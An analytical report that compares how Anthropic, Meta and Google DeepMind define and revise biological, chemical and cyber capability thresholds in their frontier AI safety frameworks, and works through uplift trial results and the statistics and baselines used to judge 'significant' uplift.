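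The revision did change which models cross the threshold. Anthropic lowered the required damage from "far beyond" COVID-19 to "comparable", which made the threshold easier to reach, so it would no longer be enough to argue that a model could not help with anything so extreme. But it also replaced "significantly help" with "functionally substitute", which made the threshold harder to reach. A model that halved the time an expert team needed, but could not replace the missing specialist, might have crossed the version 3.0 threshold and would not cross the new one. Version 2.2 had explicitly included "substantially accelerating existing processes" as one of the ways to cross. Anthropic's best defence is that the revision may well express what it had meant all along, since the appendix to version 2.2 already described something close to substitution by requiring junior biologists to perform like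 a world-class team.

### Mythos 5

The difference between helping and substituting mattered two weeks later, in the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had crossed CB-1 and not CB-2. According to gentic.news, Anthropic applied protective measures for both thresholds.

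Anthropic reached its CB-1 finding gradually. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4 in May 2025. In April 2026 it considered that Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the threshold, partly because the model could save even experts substantial time.

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold both refer to "well-resourced" groups, so the decision depends on the terms "functionally substitute" and "end-to-end" rather than on the type of actor. A model can make a team much better at several stages of the work while the team still needs a specialist.

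A hypothetical trial shows how both of Anthropic's statements could be true. Suppose that teams of recent PhDs attempt a harmless project that is about as difficult as designing a new agent. The success rate is 5% for teams with the AI models of 2023, 25% for teams with the new model, and 40% for teams with a world-leading specialist. The new model has made success five times as likely, which most people would call significant uplift. But it has closed only about 57% of the gap between teams with the 2023 models and teams with a specialist (20 of 35 percentage points). Whether that counts as functional substitution depends on a cut-off that Anthropic has not set. Without one, a company could say that even a model that closed 90% of the gap fell just short of substitution.

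The distinction is therefore coherent under version 3.3, but it is harder to defend under the wording that Anthropic had just replaced. "Significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" nearly repeats the version 3.0 threshold, which covered significant help to threat actors and gave moderately resourced teams only as an example. Under that threshold, Anthropic could have reached the same verdict only by arguing about the outcome, for instance that the help was limited to known weapons or to weapons no worse than COVID-19. Mythos 5 would have crossed the threshold if the help extended to creating and deploying weapons with greater potential for damage. The new wording did determine how much Anthropic had to prove, but the timing alone does not show that Anthropic changed it to avoid this result. Anthropic applied extra protection anyway, which suggests that it had little to gain from avoiding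 it.

gentic.news argues that the difficulty of measuring such abilities creates a bias towards "not crossed". A developer can easily find evidence that a model helps with part of the work, but it can hardly ask a team to build a new weapon from start to finish, so conclusive evidence of a crossing may never arrive. The article proposes intermediate warning levels, which a model would reach on weaker evidence. This criticism applies more strongly to CB-2 now than it would have under version 2.2, when Anthropic had to treat doubt as a crossing. The decision to protect against both kinds of misuse had much the same effect for Mythos 5, but the current policy does not tie that protection to doubt in the same way.

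Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new CB-2 wording among the policy changes. According to a summary on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic again did not claim that its models could replace the scarce experts. It rated the risk from both known and novel weapons as low but stressed its substantial uncertainty about novel ones. It also disclosed that people had used some models without the required biological safeguards, although it found no evidence of misuse. For a model that has crossed CB-1, a low rating depends heavily on those safeguards being in place.

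Anthropic reached the same CB-2 verdict for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, after tests that included automated tasks and studies with human participants. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, highlights how much the finding depended on the human studies. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from the Opus 4.8 system card of 28 May. They describe Anthropic's assessment as testing whether models can "substitute for or meaningfully accelerate" expert researchers. Acceleration is easier to measure than substitution, but even a large acceleration does not cross the revised threshold unless the team can also do without the specialist.

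## What uplift trials can show about "significant" uplift

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote biological thresholds that depend on how much a model helps people, but they used "significantly" and "meaningful" instead of specifying an amount. The most direct way to measure this help is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly divide people into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the model, while the control group has only the baseline tools, usually an ordinary internet connection. Because chance decides who gets the model, a large gap between the groups' results is probably due to the model.

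Few developers had published such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### Difference and ratio

There are two common ways to express the result of an uplift trial:

- Difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it
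- Ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

They can rank the same two cases in opposite orders, as these hypothetical figures show.

| Task | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 3% | 2 percentage points | 3 |
| Easier | 25% | 60% | 35 percentage points | 2.4 |

The ratio is higher for the hard task, but the difference is much larger for the easier one. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 20 successes on the hard task and 350 on the easier one. A company that defined "significant" as "at least 2.5 times as likely to succeed" would count only the hard task, while one that defined it as "an increase of at least 10 percentage points" would count only the easier task.

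The difference in success rates is closer to the purpose of a threshold than the ratio is, because multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes. The ratio is useful when nobody knows the real success rate, because it shows how many times a model multiplies the danger, whatever its original size. But the ratio is limited because no success rate can exceed 100%. It can be at most 4 if 25% of the control group succeed, and at most 2 if 50% do.

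A trial can therefore miss a model's helpfulness if its tasks are too easy. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but even the people with only the internet did surprisingly well on every task, which left the model little room to improve their results.

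### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of novices in a biology laboratory. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus.

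The researchers gave 77 people internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The trial's main measure, which the researchers chose before it began, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference is −1.4 percentage points and the ratio is 0.79. But the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with AI being a serious hindrance or a considerable help.

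The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They later calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that, under the model, the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range. The probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis, but it uses much more of the data.

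Tasks on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models, also from 2025, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the question sets without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three.

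Both trials provide evidence on whether AI gives novices "meaningful" or "significant" help, and they used models released at about the same time. If a framework does not specify which outcome to measure, the developer can rely on either trial. The laboratory trial is closer to the thresholds, which concern making weapons, although its participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

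### How a small ratio can compound

A ratio of 1.4 seems modest, but making a weapon takes many steps, and a person has to succeed at all of them. Suppose there are five steps, success at one step does not affect the chance of success at another, and the model multiplies the chance at every step by the same ratio, *r*. Without the model, the chance of completing the whole project is the five separate chances multiplied together:

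*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

With the model, each chance is *r* times as large, so their product is *r*⁵ times as large. If *r* is 1.4, the person is about 5.4 times as likely to finish.

For example, if a task has five steps and the chance of success at each is 30% without the model, the chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If the model raises the chance at each step to 42%, the chance of completing all five rises to about 1.3%. Success is then 5.4 times as likely, but the difference is only about one percentage point.

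The uncertainty compounds too. Over five steps, the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 widens to between about 0.2 and more than 120. The low end would mean that AI made the project much less likely to succeed. A range that wide is of little use for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The assumptions are also doubtful. The steps are not independent, because a person who is good at one is likely to be good at the next. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants also chose which tasks to work on and had to pass some before starting others. The same ratio also cannot apply to every step, because about 55% of the people without AI succeeded at the cell culture task, and multiplying that by 2.62 would give a success rate of more than 140%.

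The trial gives little support to simple compounding. Compounding a ratio of 1.4 over the three core tasks would give about 2.7, but Hong and colleagues used their statistical model to estimate the ratio for completing all three and got only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The figure of 5.4 is therefore best treated as an illustration of how small gains could compound, not a forecast.

### Statistical and policy significance

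The same trial can support opposite statements about whether uplift was "significant", depending on the measure and what the word means. The *P* value in the table is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large in AI's favour if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when this chance is below 0.05.

| Measure | Result | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
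| Completing the three core tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without; *P* = 0.759 | No significant uplift |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% with AI, 55.3% without; *P* = 0.059 | No significant uplift, narrowly |
| Cell culture, only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% with AI, 62.5% without; *P* = 0.025 | Significant uplift |
| A typical task, all five combined | Ratio of about 1.4; 85.5% probability that AI helped | Probably some uplift |
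| A hypothetical project with five independent steps | Ratio of about 5.4 | Significant uplift, if the assumptions hold |

These results do not all deserve the same weight. The first was the main measure, while the third excludes people who dropped out and is one of many comparisons, some of which are likely to look significant by chance. But a developer could quote any row accurately. Active Site's summary of its own trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, calls the main result "not statistically significant" and also reports a "positive trend".

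Statistical significance concerns whether chance could explain a gap between groups in a trial, and it depends heavily on how many people take part. A capability threshold is a rule for when to act, so "significantly" has to refer to policy significance, meaning that the gap is large enough to justify safeguards. That depends on how much harm the extra successes could cause.

A result can matter in practice without being statistically significant, and vice versa. Suppose a model raises the chance of making a dangerous pathogen from 1% to 3%. Many people would want safeguards. But a trial would need more than 750 people in each group, about ten times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change by the usual standard. With 20,000 people in each group, a rise in the success rate on a harmless exercise from 25% to 26% would be statistically significant but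 might not matter to anyone.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argued in a post for METR (2026) that the result was very informative even without a statistically significant effect. It surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and some lowered their estimates of the risk. It also showed how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. He gave 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. Added to the control group's 6.6%, that would give the AI group a rate about 3.3 times as high. He also advised companies to think in advance about which results would make safeguards necessary, which would give "significant" a meaning before anyone knew the results.

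Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, go further and reject formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies. They argue that regulators and designers do not currently need a single "go/no-go" answer, and that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do. This is good advice for understanding the risk, but a developer with a capability threshold faces a yes-or-no decision. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) has a more practical remedy. It calls for reporting what size of effect a trial had the power to detect, so that readers can tell evidence of little uplift from a lack of evidence.

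### Anthropic's numerical lines for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic quantified uplift in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Difference from control | Ratio reported by Anthropic |
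|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 17 percentage points | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 38 percentage points | 2.53 |

Anthropic concluded that a ratio of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk, while a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold, and it applied the stricter safeguards.

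The caution was sensible, because small changes could have moved the result over the lower line. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been almost 2.9. The trial could help to show that a model was safe, but with a control score of 25%, no result could have reached the upper line, Anthropic's own mark for significant additional risk. Even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, and if "raw uplift" means the difference in scores, its maximum was 0.75.

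The scores measure how much of a plan the graders approved, so they are not success rates. Every participant made at least one critical error. If Anthropic had counted only plans without critical errors, both groups would have scored zero and there would have been no ratio to calculate. Anthropic called text-based trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require practical skills, materials and persistence.

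The numbers 2.8 and 5 were in the system card, while the threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy was still whether a model could "significantly help" people. The numbers were therefore less binding than a threshold in the policy would have been, because Anthropic could choose different ones for its next model without amending the policy. There is a case for this flexibility, since a ratio suited to one test may make no sense for another.

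Anthropic used other tests alongside the uplift trials to judge whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 80% that Anthropic had set as a sign of crossing. On a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on 17, well short of Anthropic's cutoff of 27. Anthropic had a cutoff for each test but no published rule for combining the results.

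### Evidence on newer models

The laboratory evidence on novices still comes from mid-2025 models. Righetti reports that the trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models appeared while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that companies use for each release.

A repeat with current models might find more uplift. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the conversations and notebooks from the trial by Hong and colleagues. In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that practical skill was the main obstacle. The new analysis found that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 41% of those people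 succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Many of the failures may therefore have come from bad advice, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The analysis does not measure how much more uplift to expect.

Anthropic ran a virology planning trial for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that people using it made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an "agentic" version of Mythos Preview, which carries out steps by itself. The ratio between those scores is about 2.5, almost the same as for Opus 4, yet Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold and thought Mythos Preview likely had. The trials differed and Anthropic had other evidence,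 so the two ratios are not directly comparable, and a reader could not have predicted the two verdicts from them alone.

Researchers have also begun to compare new models with older ones instead of with the internet. In METR's AI research pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster using either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures how much one model improves on another. To show whether Fable 5 gives "significant" help compared with the tools of 2023, someone would also have to measure Opus 4.6 against those tools.

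## Meta's threshold of "uniquely" enabling a catastrophe

Meta's first safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025), placed a model at its highest level only if the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. The level therefore depended on both how much the model helped and whether anything else could have given the same help. Meta published the framework on 3 February 2025 and replaced most of this wording in April 2026, around the launch of its Muse models.

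### Outcomes, scenarios and levels

Meta first listed six catastrophic outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each, it wrote one or more threat scenarios describing how someone might bring the outcome about, and gave examples of the "enabling capabilities" a model would need.

One outcome is the spread of known medium-impact weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small cells of such people learn enough to complete complex chemical and biological work. The enabling capabilities are graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant speciality, and the ability to summarise technical information for non-experts.

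Meta required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It also had to be "net new", meaning that people could not achieve it at that scale or cost with existing tools. Meta argued that thresholds based on outcomes would last longer, because the catastrophes worth preventing change less than models' abilities do. The Frontier Model Forum adds that this approach is meant to allow for dual use, since the same knowledge can be used for both medicine and weapons.

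| Level | What the model does | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Would not give "significant uplift" towards carrying out a scenario | Release |
| High | Gives "significant uplift" but does not enable anyone to carry out a scenario | Do not release; reduce the risk to Moderate |
| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment | Stop development |

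Meta explained "significant uplift" as help that "significantly enhances performance" on key tasks, which repeats the degree term. In a footnote, Meta said the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive metrics for uplift. Experts would discuss the evidence, and senior decision-makers would approve the final assessment.

### What "uniquely" excludes

In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still count as "uniquely" enabling a scenario if another model or a small group of human experts could also enable it.

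Meta's appendix answers the first question. A model is Critical if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If attackers could use another company's model instead, the scenario could occur anyway, so neither model is Critical. The result is odd when two companies finish equally dangerous models at the same time, because each can argue that attackers would use the other's. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already warned that if companies take account of the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

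The answer to the second question depends on the scenario. Experts don't help an unskilled cell unless they are willing to join it, so a model could still uniquely enable the cell. "Uniquely" is harder to apply to scenarios about skilled, well-resourced groups. If such a group could already produce an agent in two years, a model that cut the time to one year would not be essential to the result. Meta avoided this problem in its scenario for novel biological weapons by requiring only that the group "meaningfully accelerate" development, but that phrase is also undefined.

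The definitions also leave a gap between the levels. If a model enables a scenario that another available model also enables, it is not Critical, because it does not uniquely enable the scenario. It is not High either, because Meta limited High to models that do not enable any scenario. That leaves Moderate, which Meta could justify because its definition of an uplift study gives the control group "existing AI models" as well as textbooks and the internet. The new model might add nothing to what the control group could already do. The definitions would then allow Meta to release a model that can help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, which Meta probably did not intend.

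Meta's reasoning about barriers has a similar flaw. The company described each scenario as an essential step toward a catastrophe and argued that the step remained a barrier if a model did not uniquely enable it. This is true only if nothing else has removed the barrier.

### Whether High and Critical differ

The line between "significant uplift" and "uniquely enable" is clear if a model either makes an attack possible or doesn't, but much less clear if it changes the chance of success. Suppose 100 groups attempt a scenario, and 5 would succeed without the model and 30 with it. That looks like significant uplift, which would make the model High. But 25 of those successes would not have happened without this model, which meets Meta's definition of Critical. The model would stay at High if "enable" covered only scenarios nobody could carry out before, or only help that works nearly every time,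 but Meta stated neither condition.

The consequences of the High and Critical levels also overlap. At both levels, Meta would not release the model to the public and would try to reduce the risk to Moderate. The main difference is that a core research team could continue working on a High model, while Meta would pause work on a Critical one and restrict access to a small number of experts.

The pause could end without any new safeguards. Meta would first investigate whether other barriers would still prevent the catastrophe after the scenario was completed. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and retest the model, which could then move down to High. This is reasonable because completing one part of a plan does not complete the whole plan, but Meta would be revising the threshold after learning that a model had crossed it.

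### The requirement for all enabling capabilities

In its first round of tests, Meta checked whether "all of these enabling capabilities" were present. If they were, and only then, it would investigate whether the model could uniquely enable the scenario. The Center for AI Policy objected that a model could help with one important step and still avoid some of the safeguards.

The objection is correct for Critical but overstated if it also covers High, because a model could reach High by improving performance on key tasks without having every capability on the list. Meta also planned separate, deeper tests, possibly including uplift studies, to distinguish High from Moderate.

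Meta could argue that the capabilities are essential by definition, so a model that lacks one cannot enable the scenario. However, an attacker can find the missing capability elsewhere. In the scenario about small cells, a model might have doctoral-level knowledge but explain it badly, and a second model could rewrite the explanation plainly. Meta reduced this problem by saying it would account for tools that attackers might combine with its model, but the 2025 text did not explicitly mention combining several models.

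### Fixed and moving baselines

"Uniquely" gives Meta's threshold an extreme form of moving baseline, because each dangerous model that becomes available makes it harder for the next one to meet the threshold. The argument for comparing a model with its rivals is that a release decision can only affect the risk that the release adds. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and accessible.

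A hypothetical series of models illustrates both sides of the dispute. Suppose 5% of attackers would succeed without AI, each of five successive models adds 3 percentage points, and the threshold is an increase of 10 points. No model crosses the threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the fourth does when compared with the starting point, because the success rate has reached 17%. But when the fifth model is ready, attackers can already use the fourth, so withholding the fifth would only prevent a rise from 17% to 20%.

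Comparing the fifth release with the moving baseline therefore gives a reasonable result for that release on its own, but the same comparison would have given the same result for the first four. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this risk creep may go undetected, in a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a model with others can help estimate what one release adds, but describes justifying each open-weight release by comparing it with the last as a "slippery slope" for a company. Open weights make the problem worse because a company cannot recall them, so each release raises the baseline permanently.

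*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of "uniquely". It argues that comparing new models with older AI systems can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, and that human or non-AI baselines would keep attention on the dangerous outcomes. The paper overgeneralizes by attributing comparisons with older AI to most safety frameworks. The criticism fits Meta much better than other companies, since none of the cyber thresholds the paper lists from them contains "uniquely", and OpenAI and Anthropic had both tied biological thresholds to a fixed year.

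A fixed year prevents the slow drift, but it becomes less useful over time. Once one model crosses the threshold, every stronger model will too, so the threshold no longer helps a company decide which of them needs more protection.

A third option is to compare the model with a present-day world in which nobody benefits from AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this by estimating the risk of each attack without significant use of AI and calculating how much AI adds. This baseline can reflect changes in computer security while excluding the effects of other AI models, which could otherwise hide the added risk. But attackers already use AI, so researchers have to estimate a situation they can no longer observe.

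Meta used a moving baseline for Code World Model, an open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. According to *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, Meta compared it with three others that people could already download: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick. Meta concluded in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) that the model posed no additional frontier risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", rated it Moderate and released it.

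The model was relatively small, at 32 billion parameters, and might have been rated Moderate against any baseline. But the same argument would support a Moderate rating for a dangerous model if equally dangerous ones were available. Including Llama 4 Maverick in the baseline also meant that one of Meta's earlier releases helped set the standard for a later one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* had described it as an unsettled question whether a baseline should include a company's own AI systems or only its competitors'.

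### The 2026 framework

The second version of Meta's framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, took effect on 7 April 2026. Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard and kept the old phrase in only one part of the Critical threshold.

| Element | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High | "Significant uplift" without enabling a scenario; do not release | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to a scenario; deploy with mitigations |
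| Critical | Would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk; stop development | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, OR deployment could "uniquely enable" one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk; develop with mitigations |
| Meaning of "uniquely enabling" | An "essential controlling factor"; the scenario would not occur without this particular model | An "essential controlling factor" |
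| Meaning of "substantially contribute" | Not used as a standard | Being a "material factor" in an outcome |
| "Net new" outcomes | Impossible with existing tools and resources | Impossible with existing tools and resources, without general-purpose AI |
| Control group in uplift studies | May use existing AI models | May use existing AI models |

The new standard is easier to reach, since a model can be a material factor without being the only possible source of help. It also closes the gap between the levels, because a model that enables a scenario contributes to it. But "material" is another term of degree, and the definition does not specify how large a contribution must be. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta uses "meaningfully contribute" and "materially enable", apparently to mean much the same thing.

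Meta clarified the difference between High and Critical by separating them mainly by timing. High covers what could happen if Meta deploys the model, while the first part of Critical covers what could happen during development, for example if someone stole the model or it acted autonomously inside the company.

Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous" in its announcement. That is fair for the thresholds, but the labels for the consequences became more permissive, moving from "stop" to "develop with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 version also allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate safeguards. However, Meta dropped the automatic pause during its investigation. It now continues developing a Critical model only if the risks are "within acceptable levels", which it explains elsewhere as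 Moderate or lower.

Meta has also dropped the requirement for all enabling capabilities. In cybersecurity, it now starts with simple hacking challenges and moves to realistic ones if the model solves 75% of those in any one category. A challenge counts as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Meta provisionally rates the model High until the harder tests are finished. Strength in one area is therefore enough to trigger a deeper investigation, as the Center for AI Policy had wanted.

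Meta only partly settled the baseline. It now chooses its list of outcomes by comparison with a world without general-purpose AI, but the control group in an uplift study can still use existing AI models. Such a study could find little uplift from a model that makes a large difference compared with having no AI. The cyber scenarios are also ambiguous because they concern attacks that cost much less, or take much less time, than is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities", and Meta defines "Frontier AI" as models it is developing itself. Taken literally, that baseline could still include every other company's models.

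### The Muse models

Muse Spark, which powers the Meta AI assistant, was the first model Meta judged under the new text. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as High before safeguards. Meta then added safeguards, including refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, judged the remaining risk to be Moderate or lower, and released the model in Meta AI.

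The rating shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical virology, well above human experts but almost the same as the 49.5% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Meta also compared it with open-weight models on tasks that might otherwise stop an attacker. The table gives the share of tasks on which Meta judged that the answers would possibly or likely enable an attacker.

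| Tasks | Muse Spark | Strongest open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 67% | 53% |
| Biological threats | 50% | 56% |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 92% | 92% |

The comparison with open-weight models is more relevant for a moving baseline, because attackers can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Muse Spark added something over those models in chemistry and little or nothing elsewhere, so it would have been hard to argue that it "uniquely" enabled a scenario. Meta wrote that it focused "most on the absolute performance" of the model, and by that measure the results were high enough to worry about.

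It is less clear whether Meta believed the model had crossed the threshold. In one part of the report, Meta says Muse Spark demonstrated the ability to substantially contribute to a scenario. Elsewhere it says the model "likely" reached High, or that Meta could not rule this out. Meta also reported that experts disagreed about which scores would translate into real-world help, so the tests could not settle what counts as a "material factor".

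In its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers a variant of the model, Meta again could not rule out High for chemical and biological risk. In Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published in July, it could not rule out High for cybersecurity either, although it had rated the original Muse Spark Moderate or lower in that area. It released version 1.1 after adding safeguards. These findings fit the 2026 wording better than the 2025 wording. The 2026 threshold applies if a model "could" substantially contribute, so a company that cannot rule out a contribution has nearly conceded that the model meets it, whereas the 2025 version of Critical required a finding that the model "would" uniquely enable an attack.

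## Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Each describes the level of ability at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define a level, Google traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities the model would need. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 (May 2024), 2.0 (February 2025), 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026).

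Since version 3.0, Google has treated a model that reaches no critical capability level as an acceptable risk for release and further development. If a model reaches a level for misuse, Google must judge that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable before releasing the model to the public.

### The weapons level

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind (2024) set two levels for biological weapons. A model reached the first by "significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known threats, and the second by significantly enabling an expert to develop new ones.

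In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) replaced both with a single level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached this level if it could "significantly assist a low-resourced actor" with scientific protocols that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The help also had to result in a "substantial increase" in the actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event.

Here, "significantly" describes the model's help, and "substantial" describes the increase in a person's ability to cause mass casualties. A model could halve the time a person needs to complete a protocol, which may be significant help, but barely change that ability if the person still cannot obtain the pathogen. An uplift trial could measure the time saved, but evaluators would have to infer the change in ability, and Google gave no rule for doing so.

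The change from "non-expert" to "low-resourced" also affects whom an evaluator should recruit, because the two terms describe different people. An unemployed virologist is an expert with few resources, and a wealthy group may have no scientific expertise.

The main text of version 2.0 defines none of the three terms. It comes closest in its security advice, where it describes low-resourced actors as unlikely to be able to steal a model, but this concerns their hacking ability, not their money or laboratory skill. Version 1.0 was slightly clearer. It defined an expert as someone with a "PhD or above" and gave examples of significant help, such as detailed instructions for developing an agent.

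Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* version 3.0 (2025) removed the words "significantly" and "substantial" instead of defining them. Version 3.1 (2026) kept the new wording.

| Variable | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Versions 3.0 and 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "Significantly enabling" | "Significantly assist", leading to a "substantial increase" in ability | Uplift in "reference scenarios" that results in "additional expected harm" |
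| Actor | Non-expert, or expert with a doctorate | "Low-resourced actor" | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Baseline | "Other means" (non-expert level only) | None in the main text | No generative AI (footnote) |
| Outcome | Severe harm from known threats, or a high-severity incident from new ones | "Mass casualty event" | Harm at "severe scale" |
| Reliability | None given | None given | None given, but it affects expected harm |

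In its announcement of version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had "sharpened" its definitions. This is true of the baseline, which now specifies that the control group should not have access to chatbots. The claim is less accurate for the rest, because the framework does not define "low to medium resourced" or "severe" and does not list the reference scenarios.

Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose that the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people is 0.1% without AI and 0.2% with the model. The additional expected harm is:

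(0.002 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year

Whether the model has reached the level depends on whether "at severe scale" describes the attack or the additional expected harm. If it describes the attack, the model has reached the level, because 10,000 deaths are surely severe. If it describes the additional expected harm, ten deaths a year may not be enough. The first reading also sets no minimum for the model's contribution, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.1001% would count too.

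The new wording also makes the level partly a risk threshold. To calculate expected harm, Google would need to know how many people are likely to attempt an attack and how well society's defences would work, and no test of a model can measure either.

Google uses a different baseline when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, one that takes into account which other models are publicly available. It reasons that a release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards. The fixed baseline therefore prevents risk creep when Google classifies a model, but risk creep can return when Google decides how much protection the model needs. This is still better than using a moving baseline throughout, because Google has to recognise that the model is dangerous.

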